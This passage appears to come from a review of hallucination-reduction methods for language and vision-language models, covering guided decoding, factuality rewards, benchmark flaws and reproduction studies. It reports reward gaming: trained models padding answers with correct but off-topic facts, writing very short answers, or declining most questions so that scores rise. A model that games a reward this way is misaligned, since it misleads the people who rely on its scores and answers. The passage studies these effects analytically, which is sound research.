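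No weight in the table beats greedy decoding on all six measures. Mañas and colleagues put the best weight at about 0.25 for COCO and 1 for AMBER, and they have a plausible explanation for the difference. Their detector finds an average of 21.4 objects in a COCO photograph and 9.9 in an AMBER one, so each object named in a COCO caption adds less to the coverage score. Someone using MRGD on other photographs would have to test different weights on labelled examples to find a suitable one.

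The coverage scorer is a poor guide on its own. Moving from w = 0.25 to w = 0 raises AMBER coverage by half a point but more than doubles the share of false objects. One printed example shows an autumn hillside with water and a boat below. The greedy caption omits the boat. The w = 1 caption includes the boat but omits some terraced steps. The w = 0 caption includes both but adds a train car, tracks, people and a bridge. Mañas and colleagues selected this example, and their labeling is debatable. They count the "staircase" in the greedy caption as a hallucination but accept the "steps" in the w = 0 caption.

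Most of the competing methods can't be compared on omission, because six of the eight fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 that Mañas and colleagues list have no coverage figure for COCO. CLIP-guided decoding reached a CHAIRi of 9.48% with 80.11% coverage, and MRGD at w = 0.25 was better on both.

#### Newer captioning models

The gains are smaller for newer generators, but the trade-off is easier to manage:

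| Generator | Decoding | COCO: CHAIRi | COCO: coverage | AMBER: false objects | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Greedy | 5.82 | 71.45 | 6.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | MRGD, w = 1 | 4.38 | 69.54 | 4.1 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | MRGD, w = 0.5 | 4.76 | 71.47 | 4.8 | 68.9 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | Greedy | 6.06 | 70.17 | 5.3 | 58.4 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | MRGD, w = 1 | 4.32 | 68.04 | 3.8 | 58.7 |
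| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | MRGD, w = 0.5 | 4.98 | 69.93 | 4.4 | 62.5 |

With equal weights, hallucination falls for both generators on both benchmarks, and coverage never drops by more than a quarter of a point. The share of AMBER captions with a hallucination also falls, from 35.4% to 28.8% for Llama and from 25.7% to 21.9% for SmolVLM-2. Mañas and colleagues sampled these candidates at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for LLaVA-1.5, so the candidates varied less, which may be one reason for the smaller changes.

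Without guidance, both newer models have about 10 points lower coverage on COCO than LLaVA-1.5. Mañas and colleagues suggest that preference and safety training made Llama more cautious. They also asked Llama for "a few sentences" but LLaVA-1.5 for a detailed description, which could affect coverage, although the two models' captions were almost equally long. Guiding Llama with the coverage scorer alone raised its coverage by 2.7 points.

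### Coverage without a coverage scorer

VisVM has no scorer for missing objects, yet its captions cover more than greedy ones do. Wang and colleagues measured coverage on AMBER:

| Generator | Greedy | CLIP-guided | VisVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 63.9% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.5% | 75.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.4% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7% | 52.4% | 56.1% |

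For LLaVA-Next-7B, best-of-30 reached 65.3% and tree search 67.3%. CLIP probably scores detailed sentences somewhat higher, since a sentence that describes more of the picture can match it better. If VisVM scores longer captions higher, that may also help.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, lowered object coverage in their comparison. The original LLaVA-1.5 covered 49.7% of the objects, while three versions trained to hallucinate less covered 48.9%, 46.8% and 44.3%. CSR, the version with the lowest CHAIRs, also had the lowest coverage. Here, part of the improvement from training may well have come from describing less of the image.

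Wang and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that VisVM doesn't reduce hallucination by producing short captions. Their figures don't quite prove this, because they measured CHAIR on COCO photographs and coverage on AMBER photographs. MRGD's hallucination scorer raised coverage on AMBER and lowered it on COCO, so higher coverage on one dataset doesn't guarantee higher coverage on the other. Reporting COCO coverage for the same 500 captions would settle this.

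Guided decoding can also leave out a lot more. PSRD, which also uses contrastive decoding, lowered the AMBER coverage of LLaVA-Next-7B by more than 10 points.

For ViMaR, Deria and colleagues report hallucination rates and preferences but not coverage. The method should do well on coverage, because its second stage adds sentences about objects that the first caption missed. However, extra sentences don't always add information. ViMaR's printed caption of a living room describes the curtains under the heading "Window Treatments" and again under "Curtains".

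### Copying the source

Choi and colleagues monitored copying in their dialogue tests of KCTS with a copy score:

copy score = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the reply into the reference passage. An exact copy scores 100%. Even unrelated sentences have some letters in the same order, so a score of 50% doesn't mean half the reply came from the passage. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing methods.

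| | Copy score | UniEval naturalness | Replies judged unnatural copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Flan-T5-XL | 37.1 | 71.7 | 12% |
| FUDGE | 54.0 | 73.7 | 21% |
| KCTS | 51.9 | 62.3 | 17% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 37.8 | 76.4 | not rated |
| ChatGPT | 39.7 | 57.6 | 4% |

All five guided methods that Choi and colleagues tested raised the copy score, to between 50.1 and 56.6. Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL and ChatGPT gave better-grounded replies than any of them, with copy scores below 40. Replies can therefore be well grounded without this much copying, and guided decoding seems to rely on it more than those two models do.

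When KCTS guided only the first five tokens of each reply and the unguided generator wrote the rest, the copy score rose to 48.2, three-quarters of the increase from guiding the whole reply. This fits the idea that a guided opening often starts to repeat the passage and the generator then continues repeating it. The copying also makes the groundedness gain from those five tokens a little less impressive.

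KCTS does better in the human ratings. Choi and colleagues separately averaged the groundedness ratings of replies that the raters agreed were not copies. Among these, KCTS scored 0.43 points higher than the unguided generator on the three-point scale, compared with 0.42 across all replies. FUDGE's lead was 0.16 among these replies and 0.24 across all replies, so copying may account for about a third of its overall lead.

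These comparisons are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an unnatural copy (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31) and the remaining replies come from different conversations for each method. A reply can also borrow a long phrase without a rater calling it a copy. Still, wholesale copying doesn't appear to explain KCTS's better ratings.

The fall in naturalness is less worrying than it looks. KCTS lowered the UniEval naturalness score by 9.4 points, but human raters found KCTS replies more fluent than unguided ones (2.92 versus 2.64 out of 3). ChatGPT scored 57.6 for naturalness on UniEval, while the raters gave it a perfect 3.00 for fluency. If UniEval is that far off for ChatGPT, its score for KCTS shouldn't count for much.

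Choi and colleagues suggest that a reply may become less useful when its copy score reaches 70%. KCTS averages 51.9, but many of its replies could still score above 70%, and the researchers don't report the spread of scores.

#### Copying in summaries

For news summaries, the copy score rose only from 10.2 to 13.3, but it can hardly detect copying there because it can't exceed the length of the shorter text divided by the length of the longer one. A 300-character summary copied word for word from a 3,000-character article would score 10%. Longer guided summaries could explain the rise.

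There is little sign that the guided summaries left out more than the unguided ones. Human raters scored them higher than the unguided summaries on completeness but well below ChatGPT's, though the raters agreed poorly on this measure. METEOR, which measures overlap with human-written summaries and gives extra weight to recall, rose from 24.5 to 31.4 with guidance.

### True statements that miss the point

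People also rated KCTS's replies as more relevant than unguided ones, and UniEval's score for coherence with the conversation rose from 82.2 to 92.8. But the supplied passage was always the one paired with the correct reply, so staying close to it also kept replies on topic. With the wrong passage, the scorer would still give higher scores to replies that stick to it.

A scorer can more easily reward irrelevant facts when a question comes without a source. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026; not the SFAD team) studied this by training a generator, Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning. Their results concern training, so applying them to guided decoding is an inference.

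Their reward relies on VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. If T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports, the full reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × J

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different parts of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared these versions' answers with the original model's.

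| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

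The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and far more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by describing him as an immigration attorney, stating that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost no information about Wildes.

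Adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The judge only partly solves the problem, since a heavy weight on detail brought the win rate back down to 45.7%. The win rate also reflects more than relevance, and Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to compare it with.

The effect should be weaker in guided decoding, because a search can only choose a page about immigration law if the generator writes one, and most candidates will probably try to answer the question. But a search that chooses one sentence at a time could still drift from the question, because a safe general statement might score higher than a riskier specific one at every step. Adding a relevance score to a weighted sum like MRGD's would be a simple precaution.

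### Short answers

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision leads to short answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50. Their own precision reward didn't have this effect, probably partly because of the "+1" in its denominator. One correct claim earns 1/2 and ten earn 10/11, so the reward favours longer answers if they stay accurate.

Another of their experiments is closer to guided decoding. They sampled ten answers per question, used best-of-N selection to keep the one with the highest precision, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The selection may not be the only cause of these changes, because the ten answers came from a new prompt that asked the model to reason first.

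The evidence is clearer in work by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one that built VisVM. They trained two small generators, Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter MiMo, to hallucinate less. Precision rose on every set of long questions, and the answers got shorter every time. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct shows what the models gave up:

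| Generator | Questions | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | About a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | FActScore biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B | About a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B | LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B | FActScore biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |

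Training clearly improved the biographies, where most of the original claims were false. On the document questions, MiMo lost seven correct claims per answer and avoided fewer than two false ones. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, but it seems unlikely that all were.

The reward helps explain why guided outputs leave out information. It is 1 if every claim in an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 if the answer contains little information. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct. An answer with 15 claims is entirely correct 46% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.46 with no penalty. An answer with four claims is entirely correct 81% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.61 even after the full penalty.

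This calculation also applies to a scorer that chooses between candidates. An accurate value model trained on yes/no labels for whole answers would also score the four-claim answer higher. The size of the effect may differ, because best-of-N can only move the output a limited distance from the generator, whereas Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

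They tried two other ways of encouraging detail. When a language model judged which answer was more informative, the answers didn't get noticeably longer, possibly because the judge penalized the errors in the original model's long answers. Rewarding the number of claims made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions.

### Refusals and hedges

A model can also avoid false statements by not answering. For long questions, Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims. On the biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers counted as correct rose from 5.0% to 44.2% after training. However, the trained model refused about 30% of the questions, so it answered only around 14% of them without errors.

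The effect was stronger on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from refusals. The reward for short questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 10%. Refusing is sensible on questions this hard, but a reader who saw only the hallucination rate could conclude that the model had learned the answers.

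Guided decoding can produce a refusal only if the generator proposes one, which may depend on the prompt. In one test, Wang and colleagues stated in half of the training prompts that the model could say "I don't know". When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions, so a scorer would have had no refusals to choose from.

Evidence on whether guided decoding makes models more cautious is limited and mixed. Token-Guard outputs "cannot answer" when its candidates keep failing its checks. DESCAPE made Llama's answers on TruthfulQA more informative and slightly less truthful, although that benchmark counts refusals as truthful but uninformative.

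Hedging is harder to detect. CHAIR looks for object words, so it scores "possibly a boat" the same as "a boat". A guided caption could therefore become much vaguer or much more confident without changing its score. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to match their tone to their confidence, but leave this to future work. A useful test of guided decoding would be to give a generator the same questions with and without a scorer, count the refusals and hedges, and compare accuracy only on the questions that both versions answered.

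## Whether the measured reductions hold up

Most results so far come from researchers evaluating their own methods on tests they chose. The reductions could be misleading if the scorers make too many mistakes, if the scorers were trained on the test material, or if the metrics don't capture some kinds of error. Closer checks have already undermined contrastive decoding, a popular way of reducing hallucination without a scorer.

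### How often the scorer is wrong

MRGD's hallucination scorer learned from pairs of responses, so one test is whether it gives the better response in a new pair the higher score. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. Mañas and colleagues report that the scorer was right for 82.05% of pairs held out from its training datasets, but for only 67.68% of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, a dataset it had not trained on.

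The drop may exaggerate the scorer's weakness. VLFeedback contains AI feedback for training vision-language models in general, so the preferred response in a pair may have been chosen for its helpfulness rather than its accuracy. Still, the 68% figure is a reason for caution when using the scorer on unfamiliar material.

A simple model shows how much this accuracy matters. Suppose the quality of the candidates and the scorer's errors both follow normal distributions. A scorer that ranks a share a of pairs correctly then has a correlation with quality of

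ρ = sin(π × (a − 0.5))

The average quality gain from picking the highest-scoring candidate is ρ times the gain from picking the best one. With 30 candidates:

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with quality | Average gain, in standard deviations | Candidates a perfect scorer would need for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.04 | 30 |
| 82% | 0.85 | 1.73 | about 15 |
| 68% | 0.53 | 1.08 | 4 or 5 |

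An inaccurate scorer still helps, but it loses much of the benefit of sampling many candidates. Real candidates may be harder to rank than the preference pairs behind these percentages, because 30 versions of one sentence from the same generator are often more alike than the two responses in a pair.

These mistakes don't inflate MRGD's results. CHAIR compares captions with human annotations, not with the scorer's ratings, so the fall in CHAIRi already includes the effect of all the scorer's mistakes.

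MRGD's coverage scorer has weaker components. On COCO photographs, its object detector found 55.83% of the objects (recall), and 63.16% of its detections were correct (precision). The grammar tool that picks objects out of captions had similar recall (54.54%) and precision (67.04%). Coverage still rose when this scorer guided the search.

### When a higher score stops helping

In the model above, more candidates always help. That changes if the scorer greatly overrates some rare kind of false sentence, because a larger search is more likely to find one. This is over-optimisation. Suppose a generator writes three kinds of candidate:

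| Candidate | Share of candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentence | 49% | 0.80 |
| False sentence, scored low | 50% | 0.30 |
| False sentence, overrated | 1% | 0.95 |

With N candidates, the search picks an accurate sentence if at least one candidate is accurate and none is overrated, which has a probability of 0.99^N − 0.50^N.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the chosen sentence | Chance that it is accurate |
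|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 49% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 30 | 0.84 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 37% |

The score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but accuracy peaks at six. This scorer would rank the accurate sentence above the false one in 98% of pairs, so ranking pairs well doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

The published tests of sentence search show no such peak. Mañas and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10 and 30 candidates per sentence, and CHAIRi fell as the number rose. In VisVM's tests, CHAIRs kept falling up to 16 candidates. With 30 candidates per sentence, the KL divergence for a five-sentence caption could reach 12 nats. Mudgal and colleagues saw over-optimisation at 10 nats, so the point where it begins may depend on the scorer and the task.

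These curves can't show what happens in much larger searches. If one candidate in 1,000 is an overrated false sentence, a search over 30 candidates will pick one about 3% of the time, but a search over 1,000 will pick one about 63% of the time. CHAIR also wouldn't detect over-optimisation that produced wrong colours instead of false objects.

Turning points do exist in guided decoding. In Liu and colleagues' tests on summaries, stronger token-by-token guidance eventually lowered the reward for several scorers.

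### Overlap between training and test data

Choi and colleagues' results for KCTS include scores from their own fact-verification classifier. RIPA approximates the same kind of judgement for unfinished text, so a high score may partly mean that the search favoured text that this type of classifier scores highly.

The case for KCTS doesn't depend on that score, because UniEval and the human raters also rated its replies as better grounded. The dialogue test used Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on topics absent from the dataset's training conversations, so remembering the topics can't explain the improvement.

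VisVM has a different kind of overlap, between the sets that its training and test photographs came from. Wang and colleagues trained it on 9,215 photographs from COCO's 2017 training set and measured CHAIR on 500 photographs from the 2014 validation set. The two releases divide the same labelled photographs differently, so about 35,500 of the 40,500 photographs in the 2014 validation set are also among the roughly 118,000 in the 2017 training set. If both samples were random and nobody removed duplicates, about 34 of the 500 test photographs would also have been in VisVM's training data.

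Memorising the 34 photographs could not explain most of VisVM's advantage. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-Next-7B put a false object in 32.4% of its captions, or about 11 captions for 34 photographs. Even if VisVM had avoided all of these errors by memorising the photographs, that would account for only 11 of the 31 captions by which it beat greedy decoding. Memorising would probably help much less, because VisVM learned from CLIP scores, not from the object labels that CHAIR uses.

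The 200 photographs for the human comparison came from the 2017 training set, so about 16 of them may also have been in VisVM's training data.

Some of the 5,000 COCO photographs in MRGD's CHAIR test may also have been in its scorer's training data, which included SugarCrepe, a dataset built from COCO validation photographs. On AMBER, which uses other photographs, MRGD more than halved the share of false objects, so the improvement isn't limited to COCO.

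VisVM also did better than greedy decoding on MMHal, a separate set of questions about images. The hallucination rate fell from 36% to 31% with LLaVA-OneVision and from 37% to 29% with Qwen2-VL. MMHal has only 96 questions, so these reductions amount to about five and eight fewer answers with hallucinations.

### Errors that CHAIR doesn't count

CHAIR can miss hallucinations when a caption overcounts an object. For a photograph of an autumn hillside with a boat, the caption from MRGD with equal weights for hallucination and coverage mentions one boat, then two boats, then "another boat". Mañas and colleagues mark the additional boats as hallucinations, but CHAIR would not, because it only checks whether the photograph contains a boat.

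Describing a red boat as white, or a boat in front of a pier as behind it, would not raise CHAIRi. A method could therefore halve CHAIRi while leaving these errors unchanged or making them more common. Mañas and colleagues leave errors of attribute, number, spatial relation and negation to future work.

MMHal gives some indirect evidence, since its questions also cover attributes, counting and spatial relations. VisVM's lower overall rate is encouraging but doesn't show which kinds of error became rarer.

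Another benchmark, MME, has separate questions for existence, number, position and colour. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses these to test a form of contrastive decoding. Each photograph has two yes/no questions, and the benchmark reports the share of questions answered correctly and the share of photographs with both answers correct. If a model got 80% of the questions right and its errors were independent, it would get both right for only 64% of the photographs.

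Yes/no questions don't suit sentence search well because the generator has only two short answers to choose between. A better test of guided captions would have people check every colour, number and relation in the greedy and guided versions. The result might depend on the scorer. SugarCrepe, a test of whether models understand how objects, attributes and relations fit together, supplied about 7,500 of MRGD's training pairs. VisVM's CLIP reward had no such extra training.

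### Why contrastive decoding looked better than it was

Contrastive decoding, which PSRD uses alongside its scorer, compares the generator's output for the real input with its output for a distorted one. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the second run uses a noisy copy of the photograph, and each possible token gets the score

(1 + α) × score with the real photograph − α × score with the noisy photograph

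Suppose that α is 1 and that "fork" and "broccoli" both have a raw score of 5 with the real photograph. With the noisy version, "fork" still scores 5 because forks often appear with food, but "broccoli" drops to 2. The new scores are 5 for "fork" and 8 for "broccoli", so the word that depends on the photograph becomes more likely.

Mañas and colleagues found that VCD made LLaVA-1.5's captions worse. On AMBER, the share of false objects rose from 7.6% with greedy decoding to 9.7% with VCD, and the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 31.8% to 42.8%. Results on COCO were also worse. They point out that the original VCD paper tested only visual questions, not captions.

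Many of the successes were measured on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports a 7.0% improvement in accuracy on POPE from a method that uses a misleading instruction instead of a noisy photograph. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces such improvements to two side effects.

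#### More "yes" answers

The first side effect is that the generator answers "yes" more often. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so the accuracy and share of "yes" answers that Yin and colleagues report are enough to calculate how often LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" when the object was present and when it was absent. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
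|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO, random objects | "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |
| GQA, adversarial objects | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial objects | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

On the COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy even though it nearly quadrupled how often the generator answered "yes" about an absent object. The generator had been answering "yes" too rarely, so the extra correct "yes" answers outnumbered the new false ones. On the GQA questions, where the absent objects often appear in similar scenes, the generator already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy.

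This happens because noise makes the generator more likely to answer "no", so subtracting the noisy scores pushes the final answer towards "yes". Yin and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close (the table's third row). This rule uses no information about hallucination, yet it beat VCD on these questions.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in the internal layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A simple probe could detect whether the object was present from the eighth layer onward, so the necessary information was available to the generator. But VCD pushed 96.5% of the 257 false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to the "yes" score for all 9,000 questions raised accuracy to 86.86%, from 85.49%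 with greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods tested.

POPE's labels are another source of error. For the COCO questions, *Mask What Matters* replaces them with RePOPE, a revised set that corrects wrong answers and removes ambiguous cases.

#### Less random sampling

The second side effect comes from a rule that contrastive methods use to exclude implausible tokens, which removes any token whose probability is less than a fraction β of the most likely token's. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the generator gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked whether a photograph contains a mobile phone. With β at 0.1, "yes" would need at least 9.12%, so the rule removes it. Random sampling would have wrongly answered "yes" 8.8% of the time, and the rule prevents that error without any contribution from the contrast.

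Yin and colleagues applied this rule alone to three generators and three sets of GQA questions. The rule produced from about half to nearly all of VCD's improvement over random sampling. The paper describes the share as nearly all, but that is true in only some of the nine comparisons. The extra "yes" answers may account for some of the remaining improvement.

Newer results need the same check. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that its method beats VCD and regular decoding on POPE. The method samples its answers and uses the same rule, with β at 0.1. The rule can't easily explain the lead over VCD, which also uses it, but it could explain part of the lead over regular decoding if that baseline sampled without it. Comparing the method with greedy decoding would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the layer contrast.

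Bendre and colleagues tested three generators by having them caption 500 COCO photographs. The table shows CHAIRs in per cent. Self-introspective decoding (SID) is a contrastive method whose second run keeps only the least informative parts of the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
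| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the probability rule only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best with every generator, although for two of them its lead over sampling with the rule is too small to mean much. Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's adjustment with random noise of a similar size. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs was 51.4% with the noise and 57.2% with VCD.

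The contrastive methods in this test used random sampling, which puts them at a disadvantage against greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues also ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding, and both still had higher hallucination rates than greedy decoding alone. CHAIRs was 25.4% for VCD and 21.6% for greedy decoding alone.

In all three generators, SID on average raised the scores of real objects more than those of false ones. Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that the contrastive adjustment carries no signal about hallucination is therefore slightly too strong for SID, although the difference wasn't useful enough to beat greedy decoding.

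#### Does the criticism apply to scorers?

MRGD and VisVM both had lower hallucination rates than greedy decoding on captions, so a comparison with random sampling can't explain their results. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't lower the rates on captions either. When MRGD's search used only its coverage scorer, CHAIRi rose well above the greedy rate, so the search procedure alone doesn't reduce hallucination and the choice of scorer matters.

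The criticism applies more to KCTS, because its unguided baseline also used random sampling.

PSRD's results also fit the criticism fairly well, since it produced slightly fewer false objects without its contrastive part, although coverage fell too.

Bendre and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with greedy decoding and with controls that contain no useful signal. For sentence search, one such control could be choosing at random among the same candidates. This would need little extra work and would show how much of the improvement comes from the scorer's choices.

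### An independent test of factuality training

Independent reproduction is a stronger check. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods that train language models to make fewer false statements. All five change the generator itself rather than guide its decoding, so the results are better evidence about the rewards than about search.

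Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each of the five methods, following its original setup as closely as they could. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on short factual questions, biographies and other long answers. They used greedy decoding and the same automatic checks for every version.

No method reproduced its published results in full. In the common test, only two results showed a significant advantage over the untrained model. Both were on biographies, and one was due to extremely short answers. The table shows the biography results. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the training method by Chen and colleagues that rewards precision, detail and relevance.

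| Model | Supported claims per answer | Precision | Precision after removing credit for off-topic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes very little. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues attribute this brevity mainly to the short answers in its training data, though incomplete answers can also satisfy its reward.

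The released version of KnowRL shows how refusals can raise a score. Its reported accuracy on 500 short questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but this measure leaves out questions the model declines to answer. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly. The original model had answered nine of the 500 correctly.

#### Rewards for length, format and off-topic facts

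Amatya and colleagues also used each method's reward to score the other methods' answers, which is close to what a scorer does in best-of-N. The rewards often disagreed. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher on average than the FLAME model's. FactGRPO's reward gave its own model the highest score, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check. They conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality.

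Excluding FAITH's very short answers, about two-fifths of the long-form answers also contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. In one example, an early FactGRPO model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, so it described what garden designers do and listed some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1.

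Training does not account for all of the off-topic claims, because the generator already produces them before training. Removing credit for these claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO. On the other long answers, precision fell by 12.7 points for the untrained model and 15.3 for FactGRPO. A reward that counts off-topic claims does not discourage them.

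#### How far the reproduction goes

The study by Amatya and colleagues doesn't prove that the original methods fail. They trained each method only once, and some of the original data and reward models were unavailable. Their reproduction of FactGRPO used about a tenth of the published training steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

Two of the original claims also held up in part. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, and it scored 2.68 points higher on F1@100, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. In the reconstruction of FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model, factuality improved as claimed, but helpfulness fell well short of the published result.

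The results depended on the source used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the ranking of the methods changed. The claims that the article didn't support weren't necessarily false, because an article can leave out true facts.

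A human check of 300 claims found a similar bias in the web-based tool. Where both annotators agreed, the tool was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A scorer trained on the tool's labels would learn to penalise many true statements, especially ones that are hard to find evidence for.
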